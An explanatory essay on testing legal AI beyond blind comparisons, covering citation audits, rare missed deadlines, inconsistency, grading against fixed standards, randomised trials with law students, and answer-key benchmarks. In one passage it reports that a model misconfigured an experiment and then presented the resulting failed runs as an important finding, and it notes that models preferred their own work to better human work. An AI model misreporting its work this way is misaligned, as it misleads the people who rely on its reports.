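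A more thorough rewrite by a model could change the legal content, for example by turning "probably not valid" into "not valid". Schneiders and colleagues had legal experts check their own much lighter edits for this reason. Statistical control and rewriting can help show whether a result depends on obvious features of style, but neither can show that the remaining lead comes from better reasoning.

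### Time, sources and a second look

Experts may see through polish if they have time and access to the sources. Votes on citations offer a way to test this. SciArena's first votes came from 102 researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers. *Search Arena* (2025) analyses votes by general users on AI systems that search the web. The table shows the estimated effect of each feature on an answer's chance of winning, on the same kind of scale as *γ*:

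| Feature of the answer | Researchers (SciArena) | General users (Search Arena) |
|---|---|---|
| Citations that support the claim | 0.155 | 0.29 |
| Irrelevant citations | −0.154 | 0.27 |
| Greater length | 0.141 | 0.33 |

General users rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, while researchers penalised them, though the researchers' figure also includes citations that contradicted the claim. The two sites also differ in their questions and formatting, so expertise may not explain the whole gap. But the researchers' penalty for irrelevant citations suggests that many of them noticed whether a source was relevant.

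Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes. When they also accounted for how much content each answer had that the other lacked, the effect of length was small and no longer significant. Some of the advantage longer answers had in the earlier analysis may therefore have come from their content. This makes the researchers who voted look less biased, but it also shows how much an adjustment for style depends on what else the analysis accounts for.

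A smaller set of expert votes also suggests that experts pay attention to citations. In 169 comparisons by evaluators with doctoral-level expertise, Hou and colleagues found that an answer was less likely to win if its in-text citations did not match its reference list. However, every comparison was between the same two models. If one model made more of these mistakes and was also worse in other ways, those other flaws could explain why its answers lost. Evaluators can also spot a missing reference without opening a source, so this result is weaker evidence that they checked what the sources said.

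The Polish exam is the best legal evidence for this reply, because the experts who at first thought the judgments looked valid later found the invented articles. They had a detailed marking scheme and knew the field. Evaluators who have only a minute, or who specialise in another area of law, are more likely to miss such errors. Extra time helps only with errors that someone can find by reading and checking, and the flaws in Si's research ideas often emerged only when people tried the ideas.

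Organisers could ask evaluators to choose twice, once after a quick reading and again after checking the legal authorities. In the tenant's case, some evaluators might first choose the fluent answer that says she owes nothing, then switch to the plain memo when they find last year's ruling. If many of them switch, a test that records only first choices mostly measures how fluent the answers are.

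## What do other tests of competence catch that this one misses?

Evaluators who look up the authorities before choosing are no longer just comparing two documents. Other tests of competence consist entirely of such checks, or look for failures that no single pair of documents can reveal. The tenant's case can illustrate most of them:

| Failure | How it might appear | Test that can detect it |
|---|---|---|
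| False or misused authority | The advice cites a ruling that accepts emailed notice, but no such ruling exists | Citation audit |
| Rare, serious error | The system advises 49 tenants well and gives the fiftieth the wrong filing deadline | Very many cases, or cases built around the danger |
| Inconsistency | The tenant rewords her question and gets the opposite answer | Repeated runs and variants |
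| Work below a professional standard | The letter is better than a hurried lawyer's but still not fit to send | Grading against a fixed standard |
| Harm in use | Her lawyer trusts the draft and stops checking | Randomised trial |
| Gap in legal knowledge | The system does not know the thirty-day rule | Benchmark with an answer key |

### False statements and invented authorities

In a citation audit, an auditor lists the legal claims in an answer, confirms that the authority cited for each one exists, and reads it to see whether it supports the claim. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that checking for support matters more than confirming existence, since a real ruling may not support the point. In the paper's stricter version of the audit, the auditor also checks whether the authority applies in the right place, court and period, and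 whether the answer omitted an authority it needed.

Omissions are easy to overlook. The well-written page that told the tenant she owed nothing would be wrong even if every ruling it cited were real and accurately described, because it missed last year's ruling. An auditor who checked only those citations would pass it.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) audited research tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell to lawyers. These tools search a legal database and have a language model write an answer from the results, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The researchers preregistered more than 200 queries and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. They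 counted refusals and answers without proper support as incomplete.

The three legal tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the queries. Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its answers accurate. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate 42% of the time and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two. In a trial query that didn't count towards these figures, Lexis+ AI applied the abortion standard from *Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. *Casey* is a real case, so an auditor who checked only whether the cited case existed would have missed the error.

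Refusals can make a tool look safer than it is. Ask Practical Law AI, the other Thomson Reuters tool in the study, had one of the lower hallucination rates, but more than 60% of its answers were incomplete. If it hallucinated on 17% of all queries and gave complete answers to fewer than 40%, more than two-fifths of its complete answers contained a hallucination. The same calculation gives about a fifth for Lexis+ AI.

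Newer models have not removed the problem. *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026) cites an evaluation of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not consistently fall. GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Also in October 2026, a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number is growing every year. That count doesn't measure how often AI invents citations, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers wrote with its help.

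Checking by hand is slow, so Liu, Stammbach and Henderson also tested whether AI could do it. They inserted errors into excerpts from legal briefs and gave 1,300 of these excerpts to five models. GPT-5, working in several steps, did best. It had a recall of 84.4%, meaning that it found 84.4% of the errors, and an F1 score of 55.0%. The F1 score combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are genuine:

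F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If both figures describe the same set of alarms, GPT-5's precision was only about 41%. For every 100 real errors, it would find about 84 and raise about 120 false alarms. That might still help a lawyer who intends to read every source, but it would be a poor way to score a test automatically. All five models struggled with the subtler errors.

The result of an automated audit also depends on its reference database, which is the main point of *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026). Suppose a model cites 100 rulings, five of them invented, and the database contains 90% of real rulings. The software will find no record of the five inventions or of nine or ten genuine rulings, so it will report that 14% or 15% of the citations are invented, instead of 5%. Definitions cause confusion too. The paper treats the 17–33% hallucination rates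 reported by Magesh's team as rates of fabricated citations, but the team defined hallucination much more broadly.

Magesh's figures may understate how well the tools handle a lawyer's ordinary questions, because the team designed its queries to find weaknesses. The team also did not give the same queries to lawyers, and it counted a trivial false statement and a disastrous one equally. An audit also can't distinguish a strong argument from a weak one if both cite the law correctly.

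### One missed deadline in fifty

A win rate also doesn't measure how serious a mistake is, because a comparison lost through a fatal mistake counts the same as one lost through a clumsy sentence. Suppose an AI system advises tenants in 50 eviction cases, and evaluators prefer its advice to a lawyer's in 49 of them. In the remaining case, it gives the wrong deadline for filing a defence, and the tenant loses her home without a hearing. The system's win rate is 98%. A lawyer who handled 200 matters a year and made this mistake at the same rate would miss four deadlines a year.

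The benefits of the better advice may not make up for this. If *f* is the share of matters with a serious failure, *c* the cost of each failure and *b* the benefit of better advice in every other matter, then:

average gain per matter = (1 − *f*)*b* − *fc*

Suppose a system gives a tenant better advice than a lawyer would in 98% of matters, worth an extra $200 each time, but misses a deadline in the other 2%, which costs her $15,000. Evaluators would choose the system 49 times out of 50, even though it would leave her worse off by an average of $104 per matter than a lawyer who never misses a deadline (0.98 × $200 − 0.02 × $15,000 = −$104).

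A small test might not reveal a rare failure at all. If a system misses 2% of deadlines, a test with 50 cases has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of including no missed deadline. It takes 149 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. After *n* cases without a failure, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 6% for 50 cases. Showing that a system misses fewer than one deadline in 1,000 would take about 3,000 cases with no failures.

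Comparing the system with lawyers is harder still. If lawyers missed one deadline in 500 and the system missed one in 50, the organisers would need about 525 matters on each side for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few legal experiments come close to that size. The evaluators in the eviction test judge whether each answer is safe to send, so they would record a missed deadline if one occurred, but rare failures are still unlikely to appear in a small sample.

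Writing cases around a known danger takes less work, but it finds only the dangers that someone thought to include. The organisers could prepare 150 cases in which the deadline is easy to get wrong, perhaps because it falls on a public holiday or depends on how the landlord delivered the papers. To estimate the failure rate in ordinary work, they would also have to know how common such cases are. If the system gets the deadline wrong in 20% of them, and they make up 10% of real matters, it will miss deadlines in 2% of all matters from this cause alone.

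Organisers should also check winning answers for serious errors. *GDPval*'s second review of GPT-5's work covered only the comparisons the model had lost, so it would have missed a dangerous document that won.

### Right once, wrong the next time

A blind test usually collects one answer to each question, but a language model may answer differently the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped in families of four close variants. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

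The best five of the 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. When they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and variants, their average fell to 85.8%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. The same five solved every task family when one success in four was enough, so they could do the tasks, but not reliably. Across all 18 models, the gap between the one-in-four score and the consistency score ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

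Part of the fall is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 88.5% of the time. The lower score is a better guide to what happens when a legal-aid office uses a system all day, but it doesn't mean that models get worse when someone repeats a question.

These percentages would not apply directly to legal advice. Kelly's team kept a question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four attempts, which made the exam harder. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, but most legal work is text. The exam also has no follow-up questions, so it can't show whether a model contradicts itself later in a conversation.

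Inconsistency may matter most where the law is unsettled. Suppose the only precedents on emailed notice are the telegram and voicemail cases. A system might tell one tenant that her email was valid notice and tell another, on identical facts, that hers was not. Both opinions could be well argued and beat a lawyer's in a blind comparison. The evaluators would have no reason to object unless they saw the two together. This would be a serious fault in an AI judge, because people with the same case expect the same result.

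Consistency alone does not show competence, because a system that always misses last year's ruling is consistent. A human baseline is also difficult to get, because a lawyer who sees the same question four times will remember the first answer. The organisers would have to disguise the question or wait months between attempts.

### Good enough to beat a colleague, not good enough to use

Winning a comparison shows that an answer was better than the alternative, which may have been poor. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, instead graded models against the standard it expects of its own staff. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the first round gave six models 11 tasks from the group's normal work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) defines a model's score as the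 share of requirements its work met, out of those a human employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with averages of 65%.

A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, but when people graded their work, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is another reason to be careful with AI evaluators.

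Models that score 65% may have met the easier requirements, and someone still has to find and fix the rest, so the score doesn't mean that 65% of the job is done. In one task from the first round, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but gave them too small a token budget (the limit on how much text they can produce), so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Someone who read only the finished report might well have found that interesting, but a grader who checked the experiment's setup could see the mistake.

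"None on any task" is less damning than it sounds, because dropping the tasks that models can do leaves the ones they fail. Hong and colleagues had removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could already produce an acceptable chart on most first attempts, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The remaining tasks are also few and come from one employer, so the 17-point gap could partly reflect which tasks Epoch chose.

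A fixed standard can be misleading if nobody checks whether people meet it. LawNext (2025) reports a test by LegalBenchmarks.ai in which 13 AI tools and a group of lawyers completed 30 contract-drafting tasks. The best tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced a reliable first draft 73.3% of the time, which would look unimpressive without a human comparison. The lawyers did so 56.7% of the time, and the best individual lawyer reached 70%. The best tool and the best lawyer differed by only one draft, so this is not much evidence that the tool was better. The lawyers' scores do suggest that clients are already receiving, or paying someone to correct, many first drafts that would fail the test.

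The difficulty of the tasks also matters. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) describes a benchmark covering eleven fields, including law, on which the best model scores 12%. We can't tell from that figure alone whether a good lawyer would score 10% or 90% on the legal part.

### What happens when lawyers use it

Lawyers often edit what an AI system writes, and the result may be better or worse than either could produce alone. A co-author of one of the trials below argues in *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* (Insurance Thought Leadership) that the useful comparison is between lawyers who have AI and similar lawyers who don't. In a randomised trial, researchers decide by lot who gets AI. If people chose for themselves, the keenest or ablest might be more likely to choose AI, which would make it look more helpful than it is.

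The participants so far have mostly been law students. In the first such trial, reported in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) trained students to use GPT-4 and then timed them on realistic legal work with or without it. According to Legal Futures' *AI helps lawyers complete work quicker, study finds*, 60 students each drafted a complaint, a contract, part of an employee handbook and a memo to a client. Graders did not know who had used AI. GPT-4 made the students much faster on all the tasks, but improved quality only slightly and inconsistently.

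Newer tools improved quality more. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz and other colleagues gave upper-level students six tasks to complete with no AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, or with Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources. The trial had 127 participants, according to BABL AI's *Study Shows Legal AI Tools Can Improve Work Quality, Speed*. Both tools significantly improved the students' work. They also raised productivity on five of the six tasks, by about 38% to 115% with Vincent and 34% to 140% with o1-preview. If quality stays the same, a 140% gain means a one-hour job takes 25 minutes.

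The trial also shows why a grade for quality is not enough. AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports that students using o1-preview produced deeper analysis but also introduced new hallucinations. Those using Vincent had about as many hallucinations as those without AI. So students without AI also made false statements about the law, which gives the trial a baseline that Magesh's audit lacked. An evaluator who looked only at the depth of analysis could have preferred the o1-preview work and missed its new hallucinations.

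Using AI may also affect lawyers in ways that don't appear in their documents. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz says he worried most about cognitive decline and wanted to test for it. Midwest Frontier AI describes the trial he designed with three colleagues at the University of Minnesota, published in April 2026. About 100 students worked through four tasks in sequence. One group used Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start, and the other used it only as a final editor. Following the same students across tasks lets researchers test whether early help leaves them less able to reason about the material later. Comparing finished documents can't detect this, because a system can write an excellent memo for a lawyer who never understands it.

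These trials are strong evidence about cause and effect, but in a narrow setting. Students have less experience to add to a draft than a law firm partner, and no client suffers if they miss an error. The trials measure a person and a system together, so a good result doesn't show that the system could work alone. They also take so long to run that the models are usually out of date by publication.

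### Questions with an answer key

Legal benchmarks with answer keys are much cheaper to run because a computer can mark thousands of answers in minutes. A task might be to choose the right rule from four options or to identify whether a contract contains a certain clause. Because so many answers can be marked quickly, benchmarks are useful for finding gaps in knowledge and checking whether a new version of a system has got worse.

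A high score does not guarantee sound legal work. On the Polish appeal exam, GPT-4.1 answered most of the multiple-choice questions correctly but cited the wrong law in its written judgment. Choosing the right article from a list is easier than finding it unaided and applying it to messy facts. Hong and colleagues note that developers sometimes train models to do well on benchmarks, as schools prepare pupils for a particular exam.

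Unsettled questions are the main difficulty. As Magesh and colleagues point out, a new legal question may have no definite answer in any existing document. Someone writing an answer key can leave out such questions, which makes law look more settled than it is, or choose one answer and penalise reasonable arguments for another. A marking scheme that gives credit for spotting the relevant issues is fairer, but someone still has to judge how well the answer deals with them.

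### Where the blind comparison still does better

Most of these methods could not properly assess a system's choice between the telegram and voicemail cases. An auditor could confirm that both rulings exist and that an opinion describes them accurately, and repeated runs could show whether the system always prefers the same ruling. Neither check would show whether the system had a good reason to treat an email like a telegram, which lawyers can judge by reading its argument next to a colleague's.

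A blind comparison also includes a human baseline. Readers of an audit may be alarmed that a tool hallucinates on 17% of queries without knowing how often a busy lawyer would get the same queries wrong. Even the randomised trials rely on blind grading of memos to measure quality.

The organisers of the eviction test could therefore add some of these checks while keeping the comparison. They could run the system four times on each case, show the evaluators one answer chosen at random and search the other three for contradictions. An auditor could check the authorities cited in both the lawyers' and the system's answers. To test deadlines, the organisers could give both sides a few hundred extra cases that ask only for the filing date, which a clerk can mark without a panel.
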